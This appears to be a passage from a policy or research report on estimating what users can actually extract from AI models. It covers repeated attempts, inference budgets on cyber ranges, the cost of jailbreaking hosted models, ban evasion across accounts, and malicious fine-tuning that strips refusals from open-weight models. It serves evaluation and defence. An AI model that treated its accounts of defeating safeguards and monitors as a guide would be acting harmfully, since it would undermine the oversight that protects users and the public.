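If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, 45 give 90%, and 90 give 99%. A success rate that looks negligible in a table can become near-certain success for a user who makes a few dozen attempts. OpenAI's study of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which a later section describes, includes such an estimate.

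An evaluator does not know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Wei and colleagues use a standard formula from Chen and co-authors (2021). If *n* runs of a task produced *c* successes, then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, 12 runs with 3 successes allow 495 choices of four runs, of which 126 contain no success, so pass@4 is about 75%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula gives 68%. The simpler method comes out too low on average when the number of runs is small.

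The estimator cannot extrapolate beyond the evaluator's runs. It requires *k* to be no larger than *n*, and it returns zero if no run succeeded. If a task has a true success rate of 5%, an evaluator who tries it 12 times would see no successes about 54% of the time and report that the model cannot do it, although a user with 45 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why averages rise more slowly

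The calculation above is for one task. Published scores are usually averages over many tasks, and an average rises more slowly with extra attempts if some tasks are much harder than others. In the invented example below, both sets of tasks have an average success rate of 5% on one attempt. Every task in set A has a rate of 5%, while in set B one task in ten has a rate of 41% and the rest have a rate of 1%.

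| Attempts per task | Set A, average pass@k | Set B, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 15 | 54% | 23% |
| 45 | 90% | 43% |
| 135 | 99.9% | 77% |

Extra attempts on set B soon solve the easy tasks, and most of the money then goes to tasks that the model almost always fails. If the success rate on those tasks were zero instead of 1%, no number of attempts would solve them. An evaluator who applies the simple formula to an average score will therefore overestimate how many tasks repeated attempts can solve, unless all the tasks are equally hard.

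### When repetition helps

Extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a success, which is easier with an exploit than with a laboratory protocol. A beginner who picks at random from 45 draft protocols, two of them sound, has about a 4% chance of getting a sound one, no better than asking once.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly AISI researchers, tested how much models benefit from learning whether their answers are correct. Models could submit many answers to the same question. In one condition they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3-point figure is generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers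 was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. A small pilot suggested that another language model could often pick out the right answer, so users without a reliable check may still get part of the benefit.

The attacker must also be able to try again after failing. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset, which they call non-stateful, and targets that an attacker cannot reset, which they call stateful. A program file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful because the attacker can restore it and start again as often as they like, whereas a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords is stateful. For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt, so pass@1 is the relevant score.

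Many real targets fall between these cases. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting a defender who ends the attack for good. With unlimited attempts, the chance of eventual success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If *p* is 5% and *d* is 10%, this comes to about 34%, and if *d* is 50%, it is below 10%. Paying for more attempts cannot raise these limits, whereas an attacker who is never noticed would eventually succeed. However, the limits apply to a single victim, so a criminal who does not care which company pays the ransom can make one attempt on each of 45 companies and, if the outcomes are independent, have a 90% chance of at least one success.

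### Five ways to spend $36

Wei and colleagues tested how far a small budget goes with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from 2024. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a flawed program or system. They came from three collections:

- InterCode CTF, taken from a competition for high-school students. The researchers dropped ten of its 100 exercises because they no longer worked, used 54 to develop improvements and kept 36 for testing.
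- NYU CTF, 200 exercises from New York University's annual competition.
- Cybench, 40 exercises from four other competitions.

The researchers then used additional computing power in five ways. The table shows the average number of InterCode test exercises solved, out of 36, calculated from the researchers' failure counts. The starting values differ slightly, probably because they come from different sets of runs.

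| Kind of spending | When | Exercises solved out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attempt | during use | 20.9 with one attempt, 29.0 with ten |
| Rewriting the model's instructions after each failure | during use | 19.8 with one attempt, 29.3 with ten |
| Allowing longer runs | during use | 17.3 with 10 rounds of interaction, 20.9 with 30 |
| Improving the agent software | before use | 19.8 before, 22.8 after two revisions |
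| Training the model on its own successes | before use | 19.8 before, 19.2 after |

Eight hours of computing on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline. This cost less than $36 for the whole test set, or about $1 per exercise. The baseline was a 58% success rate on a single attempt, so a 40% relative gain brings it to about 81%. Because the result compares one attempt with many, it applies only to targets that can be reset between attempts.

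Rewriting the instructions improved performance most for a given budget, and Wei and colleagues conclude that tests based on plain repetition understate the danger. However, their failure counts suggest that the difference was fairly small. Rewriting solved about one more exercise than plain repetition after five attempts, and about a third of an exercise more after ten. Most of the gain came from making more attempts, with or without rewriting.

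The gains were much smaller on targets that an attacker cannot reset. Longer runs stopped helping at 40 rounds, which took about 2.5 processor-hours. Revising the agent software let it solve roughly three more exercises, but seven further revisions added nothing. The evidence on self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that light training on just 33 successful runs improved scores at every number of attempts they tried, but their failure counts show no improvement on a single attempt. Heavier training made the model's attempts more alike, which makes repeating them less useful. Self-training also used most of the budget, leaving enough for only three attempts, compared with 33 for an attacker who used the whole budget on repeated attempts.

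The exercises also varied widely in difficulty. With one attempt, the model failed about 15 of the 36. If all had been equally hard, about 6 would have remained unsolved after two attempts and practically none after ten. Instead, 11.5 remained after two and 7 after ten. Brown and co-authors (2024) found that the average success rate often follows the curve exp(*ak*⁻ᵇ) over *k* attempts, with *a* negative and *b* positive. (Wei and colleagues give *b* as negative, which must be a slip, since success would then fall with more attempts.) Fitting this curve to the results for one and ten attempts gives *a* ≈ −0.54 and *b* ≈ 0.40. The fitted curve predicts 75% success for five attempts, which matches the data, and 92% for 100. However, 100 attempts is far outside the tested range, and some of the last seven exercises may be beyond the model.

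Longer runs made little difference on the harder collections. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds increased the average number of exercises solved on one attempt from 2.0 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench, and from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200 on NYU CTF. Fewer runs reached the limit, but more ended because the model's output no longer followed the format the agent software required. The model also tended to repeat the same command until its rounds ran out.

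These percentages are weak evidence about current models, because the model tested is now two years old and the best results come from exercises written for teenagers. Wei and colleagues also ruled out web browsing, human advice and help from stronger models, all of which a real attacker could use. Their results are most useful as evidence that small sums can change a score substantially and that the effect depends on the kind of target.

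### Network-attack ranges in 2026

AISI has since run much stronger models on much larger budgets. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported ten runs of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, each with up to 100 million tokens. The model completed the range in three runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six out of ten runs. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three out of ten runs.

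The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts depending on the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. These are list prices from mid-2026, and prices for a given level of performance tend to fall over time. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, so a user on a fixed budget could run it nearly twice as often. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. A user could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but repetition will not help much if the model stalls at the same step each time.

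Irregular, which worked with AISI on token budgets, recommends reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose runs succeed 1% of the time when stopped at $5, 10% when stopped at $20, and 20% when stopped at $80. The cost per success is then $500, $200 and $400. A user who can start again freely therefore spends the least per success by stopping each run at $20, even though the $80 runs succeed most often. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows the same pattern on difficult tasks, where the cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows. It rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or reached a problem it can't solve.

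The newest range is considerably harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

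Once a model succeeds in every run, a larger budget cannot raise its score, and the time or money it needs to succeed becomes more informative. A model that does in 15 hours what its predecessor did in 43 is more dangerous, even though both score 100%. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because better agent software, more money or a human guiding the model could all improve them.

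Other features of the test made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. The Last Ones has no active defenders either, and setting off alarms is not penalized, so *d* in the formula above is effectively zero. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so $168 is not what an ordinary customer would have to pay.

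### Whether the curves flatten

Most models were still improving on the cyber tasks when they reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the limit. On The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, and Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. AISI's April report described Mythos Preview as still improving at 100 million tokens, but that report covered an earlier version of the model.

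A model can count as "still improving" even if its gains are small. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it is gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, judged by the last doubling of the budget. A model that gained 0.4 points from that doubling would count as still improving. The classification shows that the test has not found the model's limit, but the remaining gains may be small.

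Each further gain of the same size in success rate costs more than the last. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings at 5.4 points each. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take a further 5.6 doublings, or roughly 2.4 billion tokens. AISI reports an average cost of about $10 per run at the 50-million limit, so a run with 2.4 billion tokens could cost nearly $500. State agencies and many criminal groups could easily pay this for an important target.

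Tests in other fields give a mixed picture. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones, averaging the gain across six models:

| Benchmark | Field | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
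| TerminalBench | computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the usual budgets for these benchmarks are already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even when the budget grew more than 600-fold. A plausible explanation is that models use extra tokens well only when they can check their work, for example by running code or testing an idea. If so, the quality of written biology advice may also stop improving early as budgets grow. But medical questions are only a loose guide to hazardous biology, and other agent software might produce larger gains.

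*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a less alarming picture. It finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing during use to make up the difference. On these estimates, spending more money during use can partly replace a better model, but inefficiently. AISI's results are consistent with diminishing returns, but they suggest that recent models' performance on cyber tasks often levels off only beyond the budgets that evaluators have tried.

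The effect is also larger for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that successive generations solve harder tasks more reliably than earlier ones, and that many of these gains appear only at large budgets. AISI estimates that for models released over the past year, progress on its cyber tasks looks about 60% faster at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. AISI still uses the lower limit for long-term comparisons, because at higher limits the best models would succeed so often that it could not measure the difference between them. That is sensible for tracking a trend, but scores at that limit should not be used to estimate what a determined user could obtain.

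Performance also depends on how a user divides the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the short runs. They did not make this comparison for the cyber tasks. Evaluators who test only one way of dividing the budget may therefore miss the best result the same money could buy.

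### What a report has to disclose

Readers can interpret a score only if they know what the evaluator spent to get it. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that a reader can tell a weak model from a test that ended too soon. McFadyen and colleagues add the rules for repeated answers and feedback. For an estimate of accessible capability, a report needs at least the following:

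- the budget per attempt, in money as well as tokens, and the time limit;
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average, the best result or pass@k;
- the tools and agent software, and whether the model learned when it had succeeded;
- any training or other preparation before the test, and what it cost;
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active;
- scores at several smaller budgets, so that readers can see whether the curve was still rising at the limit.

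Evaluator skill is harder to report because it has no natural unit. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple agent program for every model and describe their results as a lower bound. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Evaluators can at least report how many people worked on elicitation, how experienced they were and how many hours they spent. If two specialists spent an afternoon on a model, their score is weak evidence of what a skilled team could obtain in three months, no matter how many tokens each run was allowed.

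## Hosted releases: what safeguards leave within reach

In a hosted release, every request passes through the developer's safeguards, so testing the model without them does not show what users can obtain. Two measurements together give a range. For the lower end, testers attack the deployed system as a hostile user would and record the best performance they reach on hazardous tasks. Accessible capability may be higher, because someone else may find a method the testers missed. For the upper end, testers give the same tasks to a helpful-only version of the model, with good elicitation, since a model should not help a user more with safeguards than without them.

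The upper figure, like any measured score, can understate what the model can do, and a helpful-only version may even score slightly lower than the ordinary model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for both versions on several biology tests. On predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35. On predicting which animal proteins let certain bat viruses into cells, Astra scored 0.42 and its helpful-only version 0.45. For the mutation test, OpenAI reports the higher result, which is a sensible way to set an upper figure.

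Refusals can also lower a score that readers take as a measure of capability alone. OpenAI tested Astra on 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, which scientists had written up from their own work. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of them, and the adjusted score is accurate only if Astra would have done equally well on those. Its score with no refusals could be anywhere from 48%, if it would have got all of them wrong, to 72%, if it would have got them all right. Even the lowest of these scores is above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but if the threshold were 55%, the result would depend on how refusals were treated.

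### How safeguards move the curve

The distance between the two figures can be large, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos pair shows. Where a given user ends up depends mainly on whether they can afford to get past the safeguards. Let L(*b*) be the score a user with budget *b* gets without defeating the safeguards, H(*b*) the score the same budget would buy on a helpful-only model, and C the cost to that user of defeating the safeguards. Then, roughly,

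A(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*) ≈ max{L(*b*), H(*b* − *C*)},

where the second term counts only if *b* is larger than *C*. The user pays C first and spends what is left on ordinary elicitation.

As an invented example, suppose L is 5% at every budget, while H is 30% for $100 and 50% for $1,000. Suppose also that defeating the safeguards costs $900. A user with $500 stays at 5%. A user with $1,000 has $100 left after defeating the safeguards and reaches 30%, instead of the 50% they would reach without safeguards. A user with $10,000 has $9,100 left and reaches at least 50%, so the safeguards hardly affect them.

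There is good evidence for this picture, at least for questions and answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes finding a universal jailbreak for every system the institute tested, meaning an attack that gets the system to answer many kinds of request that it should refuse. In the notation above, C was therefore finite every time. The answers obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

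### Reporting scores before and after mitigation

A developer that publishes only one of the two figures leaves readers unable to tell how much depends on the safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, which in practice often means a helpful-only version that the developer has to make specially for testing. A post-mitigation model has had refusal training, filters or both. The combination of results suggests what to do:

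| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to host or to release with open weights | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe to host with restrictions, but not to release with open weights | Needs better safeguards before any release |

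Bowen and colleagues reviewed the industry in early 2025 and found that companies rarely reported results for models both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, and Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term. Meta published a single sentence about biological and chemical risks for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's report on o1 did compare the two versions. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the versions with safeguards.

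To illustrate their case, Bowen and colleagues tested four 2024 models on chemistry. They had no helpful-only versions of the models, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice questions related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough that the models almost never refused. A language model then rewrote the questions as open requests resembling real attempts to get dangerous help. A filter selected the 39 requests it classed as unsafe, and a separate automatic grader judged whether each model complied.

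| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Accuracy alone would have grouped o1 with GPT-4o, which complied with far more requests, and compliance alone would have grouped it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was much less accurate. The test therefore supports the argument that readers need both numbers, but the numbers are rough. A model that complied with 5 of 39 requests has a measured rate of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%. That range includes the 20% that Bowen and colleagues used as a dividing line. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, they call both that line and the 60% line for accuracy arbitrary.

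The compliance rates also come from simply asking the model, apparently without any serious effort to overcome a refusal. A lower estimate of accessible capability is justified only if testers have tried hard to get round the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues recommend separately evaluating how easily users can do this.

One objection to reporting both helpful-only scores and refusal rates is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that governments also need to know how well safeguards will work on later, more capable models. For estimates of accessible capability, the objection holds only for the first argument. A low helpful-only score from a thorough test puts an upper limit on what any user can get from the system, with or without safeguards. A high refusal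 rate sets no such limit, because it doesn't show what a more skilled attacker could extract despite the safeguards or how useful that would be.

Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge that making a helpful-only version creates security risks, since someone could steal it. They answer that developers can restrict access to it and store it securely. That seems adequate for a company that already protects its main model's parameters.

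### Why accuracy times compliance misleads

Multiplying a model's accuracy by its compliance rate gives the share of dangerous questions on which a user gets correct help, provided the user asks each question only once. For a model with 70% accuracy and 10% compliance, that share is 7%. This figure is far too low for a user who can ask again.

If tries are independent, the pass@k formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.9ⁿ of at least one answer in *n* tries. Assume also that the model either knows the answer to a question or doesn't, so that the accuracy of an answer does not depend on which try produced it:

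| Tries per question | Chance of an answer | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 44 | 99% | 69% |

With more tries, the last column approaches 70%, the score without safeguards. A compliance rate of 10% means that a user needs ten tries on average to get each answer instead of one, not that capability falls to a tenth. This is little extra work for someone typing questions into a chat window. The user can also usually recognise a refusal at once, although recognising a wrong answer may be much harder.

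Like an average success rate, an average compliance rate can hide differences between questions. If a model always answers the same 10% of questions and refuses the rest, repeating a refused question won't get an answer. Evaluators can check for this by asking every question many times and publishing how much the compliance rate varies between questions.

OpenAI does something similar in one of its tests of Astra. Automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if all *n* allowed attempts fail. This is a much better guide to accessible capability than a refusal rate for single requests. But the test covers only the model's trained refusals, because OpenAI leaves out the filters that run in the commercial product.

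Single-request rates are easier to find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to succeed, up from about 2.4, but would still have about an 83% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Preventing an attacker from making that many attempts could therefore matter more than raising the refusal rate by a few more points.

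### Expert hours as a unit

Safeguards mainly increase the effort needed to misuse a model, so it is natural to measure them by that effort. The AI Security Institute reports how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The attacks worked about equally well once found, so the second system's safeguards increased the time needed about 40-fold without much effect on what an attacker obtained.

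Hours are more informative than refusal rates because they can go straight into a budget. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, 7 hours cost $1,400. That would be a serious obstacle for a curious teenager and a trivial expense for a state agency. But the unit has several weaknesses:

- It depends on who is working. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff, so C has to be estimated separately for each type of user.
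- It depends on what is already public. The 10-minute result came from a weakness that other people had already published. If someone published the attack that took 7 hours, the next person might need only minutes, until the developer fixed it.
- It is noisy. If search times vary in the way waiting times often do (an exponential distribution) and the search happened once, a result of 7 hours is consistent with an average of anything from about 2 hours to about 280.
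- It can have no upper end. If a team finds nothing in 200 hours, the result is "more than 200 hours", not "impossible".

The figures for one model or subject also do not apply to others. According to the institute, biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and its experts often found safeguards in other subjects much easier to defeat. Basic, widely available attacks defeated the safeguards on some recent systems. Evaluators cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. In data from a public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the rest to how much work each developer put into its defences.

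Finding a way past the safeguards, like further training, is mostly a one-off expense. If a $1,400 search gives access to 1,000 answers, each costs $1.40. If the developer notices and closes the gap after ten answers, each costs $140, and the attacker has to pay for another search. A report should therefore state how long the method kept working as well as how long it took to find.

### Monitoring, bans and identity checks

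Filters act on single requests, but a developer can also respond to a pattern of behaviour by blocking a conversation or closing an account. OpenAI relies on this for biology. It reasons that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, specific help over many steps, so a single harmful answer that the filters miss is less worrying than a long series of them. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis. It is plausible for beginners but less convincing for an expert who needs help with only one step.

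We can estimate the effect of bans with the formula given earlier for targets that may detect an attacker. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of compliance, and each refused try has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. A user then has about a 69% chance of getting one answer before a ban. The chance of getting ten answers from the same account is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%. Bans can therefore stop most users who need ten answers from one account, even if most users who need only one still get it.

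This assumes that a banned user never returns. If they can open a new account and keep the answers they already have, getting all ten answers takes about 100 tries and 4.5 bans on average. The safeguard's strength then depends mostly on how hard it is to get a new account. Being banned 4.5 times is a nuisance if an account requires only an email address, but it could be a much bigger obstacle than the refusals if each account requires a verified identity. An estimate of accessible capability should therefore include identity checks, even though they don't affect the model's outputs.

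Long tasks give monitoring more chances to work. In the UK institute's hardest network range, the fastest model's median successful run took about 15 hours. If a monitor had a 10% chance per hour of stopping such a run, only about a fifth of 15-hour runs would finish. On such tasks, safeguards can lower the capability most users reach as well as increase the effort needed to reach it. The evidence that jailbroken models answer questions almost perfectly may therefore not extend to long attacks.

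Attackers can also try to stay below the level that triggers a response. OpenAI's account of cyber risks includes users who combine separately permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and products. A test that looks at one conversation at a time would miss this. Tests done with the developer's permission may instead make misuse look too easy, because if nobody bans the testers, their hours understate the effort a real attacker would need.

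### Different users get different amounts

Some developers set the safeguards according to who is asking. In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer restrictions, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for finding flaws and testing whether attackers could exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's results for a set of sensitive requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

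| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised completion by only half a percentage point because the model's own refusals still blocked nearly everything in the set. Testing the filters by switching them off would therefore underestimate their effect, since the refusals covered the same requests. A safeguard's contribution can only be judged together with the other active safeguards. The table measures how often the models complete requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training for security work, so the jump to 95% should not be attributed to permissions alone.

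Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, lists the conditions for Daybreak access as identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) adds that individual members need hardware security keys from 1 September. These keys matter because a criminal who takes over an approved account gets that user's level of access. How much capability criminals can reach therefore depends partly on how well defenders protect their accounts, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts of trusted users among the threats it considers.

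GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At launch, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and to extend it later through Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers got the general model with its safeguards. For accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk, the model refused a wider range of requests. The same set of parameters therefore had at least three levels of accessible capability on its first day.

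Published scores sometimes reflect a different level of access than readers assume. OpenAI notes that the Astra results in its 1 September announcement were obtained with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. They are reasonable evidence of what an approved defender can get from the model, but they would overstate what an ordinary customer can get without defeating the safeguards.

The arrangement changed on 5 November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI also rated this model Critical. It added monitoring for cyber tasks, along with checks on whether the model's behaviour matches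 what the user is authorised to do. By default, it accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

GPT-6 Cyber also shows a limit of the upper figure. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying a report by the news site CyberScoop, quotes OpenAI's claim that the new model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. The claim is based on OpenAI's own tests and has not been independently confirmed. If it is right, removing Astra's refusals in September would not have revealed everything its parameters could support, because two months later OpenAI got more out of them with further training. The upper figure now matters outside OpenAI because thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, although only the Red members are due to get the new model.

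An estimate for a hosted release needs a separate range for each group of users, because a single average over all customers would hide the few who can obtain the most. Each range needs a date and a description of the access rules in force on that date.

### Help that strengthens other models

The discussion so far has considered only the hosted system. In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported that outputs from a safeguarded model can still strengthen another model. In hazardous chemistry, those outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

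An estimate based on one system alone can therefore be too low, even if the testers did everything right. Suppose an open-weight model scores 20 out of 100 on a hazardous task, the hosted model would score 70 without safeguards, and the best testers obtain 25 through the hosted system. If a user could recover 40% of the 50-point gap between the two models, the open-weight model would score 40, although neither system gives more than 25 when tested separately. The result could vary widely across subjects and pairs of models.

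Closing the user's account would not undo the gain, because the strengthened model runs elsewhere. Accessible capability includes what a user can get by combining a release with other systems, so evaluators have to measure those combinations too. They should state which other models they assume the user has, and treat a lower figure from the hosted system alone as incomplete.

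## Open-weight releases: estimating the worst case

OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. One of the company's biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model as released scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy that no longer refused and was better at searching the web, which scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Anyone with the skill and money can retrain an open-weight model in the same way, so a determined attacker has no reason to use the version that scored zero.

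Users can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters and train it further to weaken its refusals or add skills. An estimate for an open-weight release therefore has to cover the versions that other people could make from it.

In the earlier notation, let V be the set of versions that a user can make or download by date *t*. For each version *m*, let *c* be the cost of making or obtaining it, and let H(*m*, *x*) be the score that a budget of *x* buys from it. Then

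A(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*) = max over *m* in V of H(*m*, *b* − *c*),

counting only versions with *c* no larger than *b*. As an invented example, suppose the released version scores 5%, a version without refusals costs $200 to make and scores 30%, and a version with special training costs $500,000 to make and scores 45%. A user with $1,000 reaches 30%, and a user with $1 million reaches 45%. If someone posts the specially trained version online, *c* falls to almost nothing and the first user can reach 45% too, provided they can afford to run it.

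No evaluator can build every version in V, so the practical approach is to imagine a capable adversary and build the most dangerous version that adversary could make.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst case before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This adversary can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on an existing one. OpenAI played this role by applying its own most effective training methods to a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models in the release.

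The researchers call the procedure malicious fine-tuning, and it has two parts. The first removes refusals, and it brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks. The second trains the model to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The second part requires a more capable adversary. People have already published versions of many open models that no longer refuse, whereas training for capability takes specialised data and expertise. OpenAI notes that a beginner probably could not have assembled some of the biology data it used.

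For biology, OpenAI gave the model specialised data and trained it to use a web browser while reasoning. OpenAI then ran four tests and compared the results with those of human experts, a helpful-only version of its hosted model o3, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Test | What it asks | Expert baseline | Result for retrained gpt-oss |
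|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | find errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | below experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers on the stages of creating a threat | about 20% | above experts, below o3, level with the open models |
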